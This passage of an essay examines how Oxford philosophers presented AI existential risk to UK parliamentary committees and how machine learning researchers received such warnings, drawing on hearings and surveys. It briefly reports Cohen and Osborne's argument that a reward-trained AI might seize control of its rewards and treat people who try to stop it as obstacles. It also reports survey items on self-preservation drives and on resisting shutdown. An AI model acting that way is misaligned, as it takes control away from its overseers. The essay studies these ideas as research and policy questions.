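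Bostrom answered with computer science. In an older program, he explained, the letter A might stand for "apple", but the program could not recognise an apple. A newer system learns what an apple looks like from many pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge to its own movements. Philosophers call this argument the robot reply. Searle had argued against it in 1980, saying that signals from a camera are only more symbols to the program. Nobody at the hearing raised this objection.

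The peers had asked a philosophical question and received a short, clear lesson in how learning systems differ from older ones, which was probably what they needed. According to Kenny and colleagues, some committees hold private seminars at the start of an inquiry so that members can learn the subject. For a few minutes, Clement-Jones had made a public hearing serve the same purpose.

Ridley already knew Bostrom, and in declaring his interests he mentioned an expenses-paid trip to Mexico the year before to debate him. He did not reopen the debate at the hearing, but seven weeks later, at a session on cybersecurity, he expressed doubts about alarming forecasts. He recalled "blood-curdling presentations" from 10 or 15 years earlier about how viruses would make computing impossible, and pointed out that this had not happened. He was applying a version of Goldman's track-record test, but to a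 whole class of warnings, regardless of who had made them.

Ridley also asked Bostrom whether Britain could do for AI what the Warnock report had done for reproductive technology. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired the inquiry that proposed rules for embryo research in 1984, and Parliament later created a regulator for the field. As Ridley told it, Britain sorted out the ethics and could then invite scientists to work there. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, had recommended the Warnock model to the Commons committee in 2016. Members of both Houses had therefore heard that a philosopher could help by settling the moral questions well enough for the public to accept the research.

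Bostrom doubted that anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place, but he thought Britain could "occupy the moral high ground" and so attract researchers who wanted a responsible employer. He was presenting ethics as a national advantage, which a committee interested in economic opportunity could easily accept.

In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge recalls wanting to be enthusiastic but measured and to dispel "some of the crazier ideas circulating", but he does not say whose ideas he meant. He agreed with Bostrom several times at the hearing, and the peers never had to choose between conflicting experts. They might have had to if anyone had asked about Bostrom's book. Wooldridge's doubts were about conscious machines, and neither man pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not require consciousness, since a machine could pursue a harmful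 goal very capably without any inner experience.

Anyone can now check some of these statements. By December 2026 conversations like the one in the committee room were routine, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Progress had not stayed narrow either. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could, half the time, complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It is still unsettled whether any such system is conscious, so Wooldridge may yet be right about that part of the dream. He had also been careful to say that general AI was out of sight "at the moment" and might be possible.

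Bostrom had called it an open question how far AI would get with reasoning and common sense in the next decade. That has aged better than Wooldridge's forecasts, but he made no prediction that could turn out wrong. Wooldridge underestimated AI's progress with language and expected driverless cars too soon. No driverless vehicles were in ordinary traffic on British motorways five years later.

### MPs ask about the Terminator

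The year before, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had asked about the long term much more directly. Its chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the session of 24 May 2016 with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". The first panel, with witnesses from robotics, computer science and research funding, took 53 questions. In the twentieth, Graham Stringer half apologised and asked whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film *The Terminator*.

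The panel did not think so. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre, said that going too far "down the sci-fi route" would distract from jobs and growth. Jennings said that nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime, and Buckingham said, "We all agree." When Stringer asked about the more distant future, Philip Nelson of the research councils said only that the future was hard to predict.

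Cotton-Barratt gave evidence next, alongside Richard Moyes, who spoke mostly about weapons. Blackwood asked how close general-purpose intelligent machines were. Cotton-Barratt said it was very hard to be confident and reported several surveys of people who work on AI. The average respondent gave an even chance of human-level ability in almost every domain by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. Still, the survey results were hard to reconcile with the first panel's unanimity, because the respondents came from the same profession as the panel.

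From there Cotton-Barratt made FHI's basic case in terms that an MP could follow:

- AI at that level could transform society, for better or worse.
- Making machines act in line with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, and reasonable people believed each.
- It would therefore be a mistake to assume that it was easy.
- With most technologies it would be too early to study the problem, since research gets easier as the technology gets closer, but the possible effects of this one were so large that people should start now.

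Apart from the forecast, for which Cotton-Barratt relied on surveys, hardly any of this is esoteric in Goldman's sense. It is an argument about what to do when the stakes are high and the experts are unsure, and politicians deal with such arguments all the time. This is probably an important reason FHI did well with them, since an MP could judge most of the reasoning without knowing how a neural network learns. An ML researcher, though, might reasonably ask what the argument had to do with any existing system.

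Cotton-Barratt asked the MPs for very little. He advised them to support research and to write rules that would still work if machines became far more capable, rather than try to settle the long-term questions themselves. He repeatedly said that he did not know enough about privacy, governance or the state of the technical work. Once, when asked whether opaque systems would have limited use in surgery, he replied "It could", which Stringer called "a political answer".

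By the end of the session the MPs had mentioned *Star Trek*, *Demolition Man* and *Captain America* as well as *The Terminator*. They had a serious question about the risks of AI, but they knew it mainly from films and were a little embarrassed to ask it. The first panel treated the question as a distraction, whereas Cotton-Barratt worked at an Oxford institute that studied it.

### An all-party meeting and a reply on a blog

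Bostrom made his stronger case at a less formal event, held jointly by the all-party groups for future generations and on AI. Martin Rees, founder of the Cambridge centre that worked closely with FHI, chaired it. The meeting almost certainly took place in 2018, although the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* dates it to 19 July 2017. One speaker's text refers to a report on malicious uses of AI published in February 2018.

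At this meeting Bostrom argued that there was a real chance of general AI within a few decades and that even people who thought it unlikely should not ignore the risk. He said that very powerful systems would almost certainly harm humanity sooner or later if developers could not control them. He also warned that countries and companies might enter an arms race, and that people might mistreat machines that deserved moral protection. He had said almost none of this to the Lords committee, where his words had more official weight.

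He also met more disagreement there. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House, expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems. Felten told the meeting to worry less about machines seizing control than about people losing it by building systems too complicated to understand or secure. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, argued that no machine can be all-knowing, because intelligence is a physical process that uses time, space and energy. The computation needed to search for a good plan grows very fast as plans get longer. With 100 possible actions there are 10,000 two-step plans, and there are more possible 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe.

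Bostrom spoke after Bryson and replied that AI could overcome this problem. As evidence he cited progress on the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human players. Bryson had no chance to answer at the meeting, so she posted two corrections with her speech.

Bryson first argued that progress on Go had not been exponential. Graphs by Felten and by Miles Brundage showed steady linear improvement that would have let people predict, to within a few months, when machines would overtake human players. Brundage was an FHI researcher at about this time, so Bryson was drawing on the institute's own expertise to dispute its director. She added that people had designed chess and Go to be fun, and that methods that work on them might fail on other problems of similar size.

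Bryson seems to have the better of the argument about the shape of the curve, though this helps less than it appears to. A steady improvement that still surprises most people when it passes human level is no great comfort to someone worried about being unprepared. Her doubt about games looks weaker now. Nobody designed the equations of fluid flow to be fun, but OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about them in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

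Bryson's second correction was angrier. By her account, Bostrom had said that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years and that a few groups, in places such as Oxford and Berkeley, were now working on it. "This is false and drives me insane," she wrote. She considered AI safety part of software safety, which engineers had studied for decades. Her own 2001 doctorate was on systems engineering for human-like AI, and she had published a paper at a 2002 symposium on safe learning agents.

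Bostrom and Bryson were partly talking about different things. Bostrom was mainly concerned with controlling a system more capable than its makers, which few engineers had worked on. But if he called this simply "AI safety", as Bryson reports, he left out the field's earlier work, and few of the legislators listening would have known enough to notice. In Goldman's account, a novice learns from watching one expert answer another, but on these points the legislators heard only one side.

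### Two machine learning researchers in 2023

The bluntest warning to a select committee came from machine learning researchers. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne gave evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into AI governance. Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

Cohen compared the danger to training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do whatever earns a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself and ignore its owner. An AI system trained on rewards might likewise learn to take control of the rewards, and people who tried to stop it would be in its way. Cohen, Osborne and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter had made the technical version of this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Osborne described an arms race between countries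 and between technology companies. He hoped governments might control advanced AI as they had controlled nuclear weapons, if they came to see it as a comparable danger.

Bostrom had been far milder in 2017, so the difference in tone had little to do with philosophy. AI had just become front-page news when Cohen and Osborne testified, and the committee was examining how to govern it. In August 2023 the committee published an interim report listing 12 challenges for AI governance, the last of which was the "existential challenge". By then many other people were giving the same warning, so nobody can say how much the two Oxford witnesses contributed to its inclusion.

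### Testing Oxford's claims

In its case study for the research assessment, the University of Oxford credits FHI's testimony with several parliamentary recommendations, but the transcripts support these claims only weakly.

Oxford writes that Cotton-Barratt's testimony of 24 March 2016 "informed" the Commons committee's call for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The date is wrong, since he gave evidence on 24 May, at the inquiry's first session. More importantly, he came close to advising against such a body. Matt Warman asked him whether AI needed its own ethics council, given that the government was already planning one for data science. Cotton-Barratt thought the data science council might be "about the right level of foundation for it now", and that the question could wait a few years.

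The stronger calls for a national body that day came from the first panel. Buckingham wanted a leadership council for robotics, Jennings a national forum for difficult ethical issues, and Nelson a national institute to cover social, economic and regulatory questions together. FHI's joint written submission may also have influenced the committee, and Cotton-Barratt urged the government to think about the long term, but the oral evidence suggests that other witnesses had more influence on the idea of a commission.

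The claim linking Bostrom's testimony to the call for more doctoral places is even weaker. Wooldridge said at the hearing, "We need more PhDs", and returned to the subject in his closing remarks. He lists investment in advanced training among the main messages he wanted to convey. Hall said the country needed to go "aggressively" for PhDs and master's degrees. Bostrom talked about Canada's public funding and the salaries that draw academics into industry, but he did not ask for more doctoral places. Wooldridge also worked at Oxford, so the university could have credited both witnesses, but it submitted this case study under Philosophy.

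The case for Oxford's influence is stronger for the Lords committee's recommendation on the misuse of AI research. Several FHI researchers contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, two months before the committee's own report. However, Bostrom did not discuss the misuse of research at the hearing. Lord Swinfen had also asked two other witnesses on 28 November 2017 whether AI researchers needed to be more aware of it, so the committee had the question in mind before *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out.

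The rest of the evidence about policy is thin. Oxford says FHI's engagement contributed to the emerging AI policies of several institutions, including the Bank of England and the G30, a group of senior financiers and economists. For those two it cites a seminar and a talk by Bostrom, but these do not show that either body changed a policy.

The Research Excellence Framework rewards such claims. It defines impact as an effect, change or benefit "beyond academia", including in public policy, according to the wording quoted by ALPSP (2017), a publishers' association. In the 2021 exercise, impact made up a quarter of a department's overall result. Departments use the form to describe the underlying research and its impact and to list up to ten corroborating sources, but it has no section for other people who had argued for the same thing.

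The standard of proof is also low. According to a UK Parliament briefing for researchers, evidence of impact on a legislature can include citations, minutes of meetings and similarities in language. These are sensible places to look, but two witnesses may use similar language because they share a view, and a committee may cite one of them because it needs a source. Claims like FHI's were common. Kenny and colleagues report that 20% of the case studies in the previous exercise, in 2014, claimed substantive engagement with Parliament.

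Oxford has much stronger evidence that it influenced a funder than that it influenced Parliament. The head of Open Philanthropy, which had committed about $115 million to the area since 2015, publicly named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he became convinced that advanced AI was an important risk. The university cites no such statement from an MP or a peer.

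## What machine learning researchers look for in someone who warns about AI

Unlike MPs and members of the Lords, ML researchers can check technical claims about AI for themselves, and their field has a standard way of doing so. A researcher proposes a method, tests it on a problem that others also use, publishes the result at a conference and preferably releases the code so that anyone can rerun it. Researchers gain standing by doing this repeatedly, and a post at Oxford doesn't replace that record.

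The shared problem is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers on which each system gets a score. A good score can quickly win respect for an unfashionable idea. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Most computer vision specialists preferred other methods at the time. The network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next entry, and within a few years most of them had switched to neural networks. The specialists did not have to trust Hinton's judgment, because they could see the score and train a similar network themselves.

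Bostrom warned about machines that did not exist, so a sceptical researcher could examine his reasoning but could not run a test to see whether he was right.

Researchers are less strict about reproducibility than their routine suggests. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked 524 people who had published conference papers how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Of these, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents generally thought the field should encourage, but not require, sharing code and training data.

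### What the most cited papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied what ML researchers present as good about their own work, using the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose influential papers because authors write to persuade reviewers from their own community, and heavy citation suggests that the community approved.

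Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every property described as desirable in a sentence. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they read. After discussing ten papers until they agreed completely, they marked the full set of more than 3,500 sentences. Pairs of readers checked 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect, so the ranking of the values is more reliable than the exact percentages.

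The team found 59 values. These were the most common:

| Value | Share of papers | What authors usually meant |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96% | A better score than earlier methods |
| Generalisation | 89% | Good results on new data or several tasks |
| Building on past work | 88% | A clear link to earlier research in the field |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% | Numbers that support the claim |
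| Efficiency | 84% | Less time, data or memory for the same result |
| Novelty | 77% | A new method or theorem |

A book such as *Superintelligence* offers little by these standards except novelty, and even its novelty is a poor match. Birhane and colleagues observe that the novelty valued in the papers was mostly technical, and that very few papers presented a new philosophical argument or synthesis as their contribution.

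Only one of the 100 papers discussed the possible negative effects of its work, and another mentioned them. The other 98 did neither, including papers on identifying people in images or synthesising video. All 100 came out before 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to submit a statement on the wider impact of their research, so later papers may address harm more often.

These habits also worked against critics whose concerns differed from Bostrom's. Birhane and colleagues worried mainly about how ML concentrates power and neglects disadvantaged people now. They remark that work like theirs is often dismissed as too far from prestigious ML research and from quantifiable results. Researchers who dismissed a philosopher's warning about superintelligence might therefore also have dismissed a sociologist's warning about surveillance.

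What people praise in a paper is an imperfect guide to whom they will listen to. A researcher may demand benchmark results from a colleague and still enjoy reading philosophy. Computer scientists also praise more than scores. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists ten popular values drawn from 100 abstracts, including openness and reproducibility, theoretical understanding, and implications for society.

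### Doing the work and talking about it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes two kinds of expertise, which helps explain what philosophers who warn about AI lack. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss that work competently with those who do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and a specialist in the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and most of the physicists who read the answers could not tell which were his.

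Bostrom had at least some ability to discuss AI with specialists, since neither of the two computer scientists beside him at the 2017 Lords hearing corrected his account of learning systems. But he had not designed a learning algorithm or beaten a benchmark. Machine learning researchers grant standing for such achievements, so they could be willing to talk with him without giving his views much authority.

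Whether this should have counted against him depends on how useful knowledge of current systems is for predicting later ones. An ML researcher can reasonably argue that it is very useful, because future systems will grow out of current ones, and someone who has never watched a model fail to train may have a poor sense of which futures are likely. A philosopher can reply that nobody has contributory expertise in machines that don't exist yet. Whether a very capable agent would resist shutdown is partly a question about goals and rational choice, which philosophers study. Wooldridge had worked in AI for 25 years and still underestimated its progress with language.

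Collins and Evans also discuss a case in which experts ignored knowledge because of who held it. After fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills of Cumbria in 1986, government scientists advised sheep farmers without using what the farmers knew about grazing there. The comparison only partly favors FHI, because its philosophers had no experience of superintelligence comparable to the farmers' lifelong work with sheep.

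### A reading test

In 2022 Vael Gates, who had interviewed about 100 AI experts on risk, and Collin Burns, an ML researcher, tested how ML researchers responded to introductions to AI safety. They published the results that December. They chose participants at random from researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. Participants received the same texts in the same order as part of a longer paid survey, and about 28 people rated each text.

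Five of the eight texts came from people who worked on AI: Jacob Steinhardt and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Sam Bowman of New York University, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Two came from Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked for Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. Carlsmith was the only philosopher among the eight writers. The eighth text was a talk by Gates about the interviews. Gates and Burns had looked for short pieces, preferably ones aimed at ML researchers.

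Participants rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the texts' approximate ranking on each question, with "=" for a tie. Gates and Burns did not rank Christiano's talk on agreement.

| Text | Author | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More Is Different for AI* (introduction and first three posts) | Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
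| *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Gates | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Bowman | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | Schulman | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Russell | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| *Current Work in AI Alignment* (talk) | Christiano | 6= | – | 4= |
| *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | Cotra | 6= | 6= | 4= |
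| *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | Carlsmith | 8 | 6= | 8 |

In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and wanted the texts to be realistic rather than speculative. Gates and Burns concluded that ML researchers preferred technical material, written by and for people like themselves, to philosophical material.

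That conclusion fits the results, but the texts differed in author, style and content at once. The author's profession cannot explain the whole ranking. Gates was not an AI researcher but did very well. Christiano came near the bottom, even though he had done well-known technical work on training models from human feedback.

Style does not neatly explain ML researchers' preferences either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes Steinhardt's contrast between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which considers the limit of very advanced systems and is willing to use thought experiments. In his essays, the text that ML researchers liked best, Steinhardt defends thought experiments as one guide to future AI. He was a professor of ML who tied the argument to systems his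 readers knew, and they may have accepted from him what they would have found speculative from Carlsmith.

Content may matter at least as much. Steinhardt mainly argued that larger systems can behave in surprising new ways, and discussed the danger only towards the end. Carlsmith and Cotra argued directly that catastrophe was possible. Participants may simply have given higher marks to the texts that made weaker claims. Gates's talk is a partial exception, since it dealt with risk at length, but it did so by reporting what other ML researchers thought.

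To separate these effects, someone could give two groups the same essay under different authors' names, or have one author make the same argument in two styles. It would also help to ask readers whether they had changed their minds, which Gates and Burns did not do. An enjoyable essay about something other than risk might have won their contest.

With so few participants, small differences in rank mean little. If individual ratings typically varied by about 1.5 points, the average of 28 ratings would have a margin of error of roughly half a point. Steinhardt's first place and Carlsmith's poor results were consistent across the questions, so they are more reliable than the order in the middle of the ranking.

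The complaints are probably the most useful result, because participants put them in their own words. They also match a reader's comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists. The commenter thinks ML researchers disagree about risk largely because they differ over how far abstract argument can lead to strong conclusions without directly relevant data. A researcher who distrusts such arguments would have doubts about *Superintelligence* no matter who wrote it.

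### How many researchers know the argument

Field's survey of 111 people, most of them academics, offers some evidence on whether researchers who ignored Bostrom's argument had ever encountered it. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mainly NeurIPS authors, and asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of a term or had heard of it but knew nothing more about it.

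| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
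| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on one another | 41% |

Everyone in Field's survey knew something about ML algorithms, and almost everyone knew something about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The survey found that 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or very well. Field wrote in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which makes the gap in safety knowledge look worse than it was.

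Instrumental convergence is half of Bostrom's central argument, but a decade after *Superintelligence*, most of these respondents had never heard of it or knew only its name. Some may have known the idea by another description, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Specialised vocabulary is also easy to miss, as the figures for the two ML terms show. But most of the group had not studied Bostrom's argument closely enough to reject it in the terms its supporters use.

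Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), so familiarity with the term would account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The relationship was clearer for scalable oversight. Among those who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

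Neither result shows that learning the terms makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to learn them. Ten of the respondents, about 9%, were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field did the study. They knew the vocabulary and were much more concerned than the academics, so they may account for part of the correlation.

Field also tried to change respondents' minds. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random: Russell on the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article about AI that avoided existential risk. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Respondents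 found Russell's passage the most convincing.

If ignorance were the main obstacle, one might have expected the serious warnings to do better than the *WIRED* article, but the test was too weak to settle the matter. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per passage. None of the passages was by a philosopher, so the experiment cannot show how much a philosopher's name would have put readers off. Some written reactions would have applied equally to FHI's work. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph.

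Of the same respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They want their field to deal with the risk but think that those who talk about it exaggerate, so a philosopher known for warning about extinction starts at a disadvantage with them.

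### Trust in the bodies that consult philosophers

Philosophers who lacked standing might have gained some from the institutions that invited them. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on which institutions ML researchers trusted. In September and October 2019 they sent a survey to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 17% answered at least part of it. Dafoe was one of the six authors, and two others worked with him at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI. So several hundred ML researchers were willing to answer questions from FHI researchers, though a lottery for $250 gift cards may have encouraged them to respond.

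Respondents rated how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's interest if it could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust), and each person rated five organisations chosen at random.

Researchers placed the most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, such as the physics laboratory CERN, with average scores above 2. The European Union scored 1.98, the Partnership on AI (a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups) 1.89, and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers trusted governments less, and the military less still. Those working in the United States gave its armed forces 0.73, less than half the American public's 1.56. Among companies, researchers had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and trusted Facebook least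 of the American ones.

Computer science professors at leading American universities gave similar answers in a 2023 poll. According to Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI*, 37% wanted AI regulated by a new federal department, 22% by a global organisation or treaty, 16% by Congress and 4% by the White House.

Little of this trust would probably pass to a philosopher whom such bodies consulted. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an organisation would use power well, to measure confidence in its goodwill and integrity. But someone who warns about AI needs people to believe that they understand the subject. A researcher may trust the UN to put the public first and still think its staff are poor judges of who understands neural networks.

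As far as the record shows, FHI's invitations also came mostly from government and Parliament rather than from the scientific associations that researchers trusted most. Committees seek a range of views, so even a researcher who admired a committee would have little reason to take its invitation as an endorsement.

An invitation from a scientific association would probably have mattered more to ML researchers, because they run such associations and their colleagues would have chosen the speaker. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

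Their survey does show that researchers can doubt a philosopher without doubting AI safety itself. Of the respondents, 68% thought the field should give safety research higher priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. A change in wording may explain part of the increase. The 2016 survey's examples of safety research included work on long-term existential risks, while the 2019 survey described safety research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Hardly any engineer would object to the later description, which still covers Bostrom's central concern but would remind few readers of *Superintelligence*.

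### Who understands the risks?

The largest recent survey came closer to asking about the people who give the warnings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had written papers on AI. The team had emailed nearly 100,000 authors in the summer of 2024, and 7.6% responded. One question was whether computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. Researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed at similar rates, so the view was not confined to one part of the profession, though this comparison does not show how common it was. Anyone who held it would have had a reason to discount a philosopher's warning before hearing the argument.

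The same team's earlier report on the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers wanted AI to reflect human values but did not pay attention to social science research. They also tended to think the public's main problem was a lack of knowledge. Philosophers may fare better or worse than social scientists, but they too are outsiders who offer expertise on human values.

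Attitudes to other disciplines vary within the field. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed AI scientists in the United States. Those who rejected ranking "hard" sciences above "soft" ones, and those who read social science research on AI, were more inclined to give citizens, users and civic groups a say in regulation. They might also be more willing to listen to a philosopher, but Bao did not ask about that.

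O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents to write down their biggest worry about AI. Of 3,718 replies, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Hype was mentioned in 5.1% and existential risk in 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers, and a sign that researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology.

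The figure shows only that existential risk was not what most AI researchers thought of first. People could have serious fears about extinction and still name something else as their main worry. Similarly, only 1.3% named damage to the environment, but that doesn't mean the other 98.7% think it unimportant. The team counted alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment separately from existential risk. Even together, these five categories add up to about 12%, or somewhat less if some replies were counted in more than one.

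Researchers' main worries about AI varied with what they expected of it. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Someone who thinks nothing like superintelligence will arrive may take a warning about it for hype. These answers date from 2024, and many researchers may have changed their expectations since then.

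Different questions have produced much more alarming answers. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, ran a series of surveys that began with a project involving FHI members. In 2023 it asked thousands of researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This result is compatible with the answers O'Donovan and colleagues received, since someone may give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

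Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the survey's framing and the focus of AI Impacts, the organisation that ran it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. Many of those who didn't were probably busy, but nobody knows how many shared Dietterich's objection.

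## How AI researchers received Bostrom and his colleagues

Ten years earlier, FHI's own survey had drawn an objection like Dietterich's. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised several of the institute's AI conferences, asked experts when machines would match people at most jobs. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused to answer. He said that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time", and that people who talked of imminent superintelligence had no understanding of AI's failures. In 2016 a public dispute over whether AI researchers shared Bostrom's fears centred on the survey.

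### Müller and Bostrom's survey

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to 549 people in four groups. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Assuming that such a machine would one day exist, respondents then estimated how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

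| Group | Replies | Even chance of a human-level machine | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance of a bad outcome | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
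| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the last two columns are averages. A bad outcome includes existential catastrophe.

Müller and Bostrom call those who directly pursue general AI a small minority of the field, but people from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies to their survey. This pulled the overall results towards that minority's views. The most cited authors are a better guide to established opinion, though only 29 of them answered. On average they gave a 21% chance of a bad outcome, which is still high for people describing their own subject.

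Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had not answered their survey, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email and got three more answers. Two of the three came from the group of most cited authors and expected human-level machines sooner than that group's average, but three answers prove very little. Müller and Bostrom had also mentioned in the invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, which may have put off people who did not want to help with it.

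### Etzioni's survey and the reply

By 2016 *Superintelligence* was a bestseller endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates, as the bioethics site BioEdge noted, and *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) had profiled Bostrom in *The New Yorker*. Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI, blamed the book for alarming headlines about killer machines. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (*MIT Technology Review*, September 2016), he complained that Bostrom's main evidence on timing was a survey whose response rates and wording the book left out. He also objected to the survey's reliance on data from Greece, but this hardly mattered, since the median date was the same for the Greek association and the most cited authors.

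Etzioni wanted the opinion of more eminent people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* notes that fellows have usually made significant contributions to the field for at least ten years. The question, which included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

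| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

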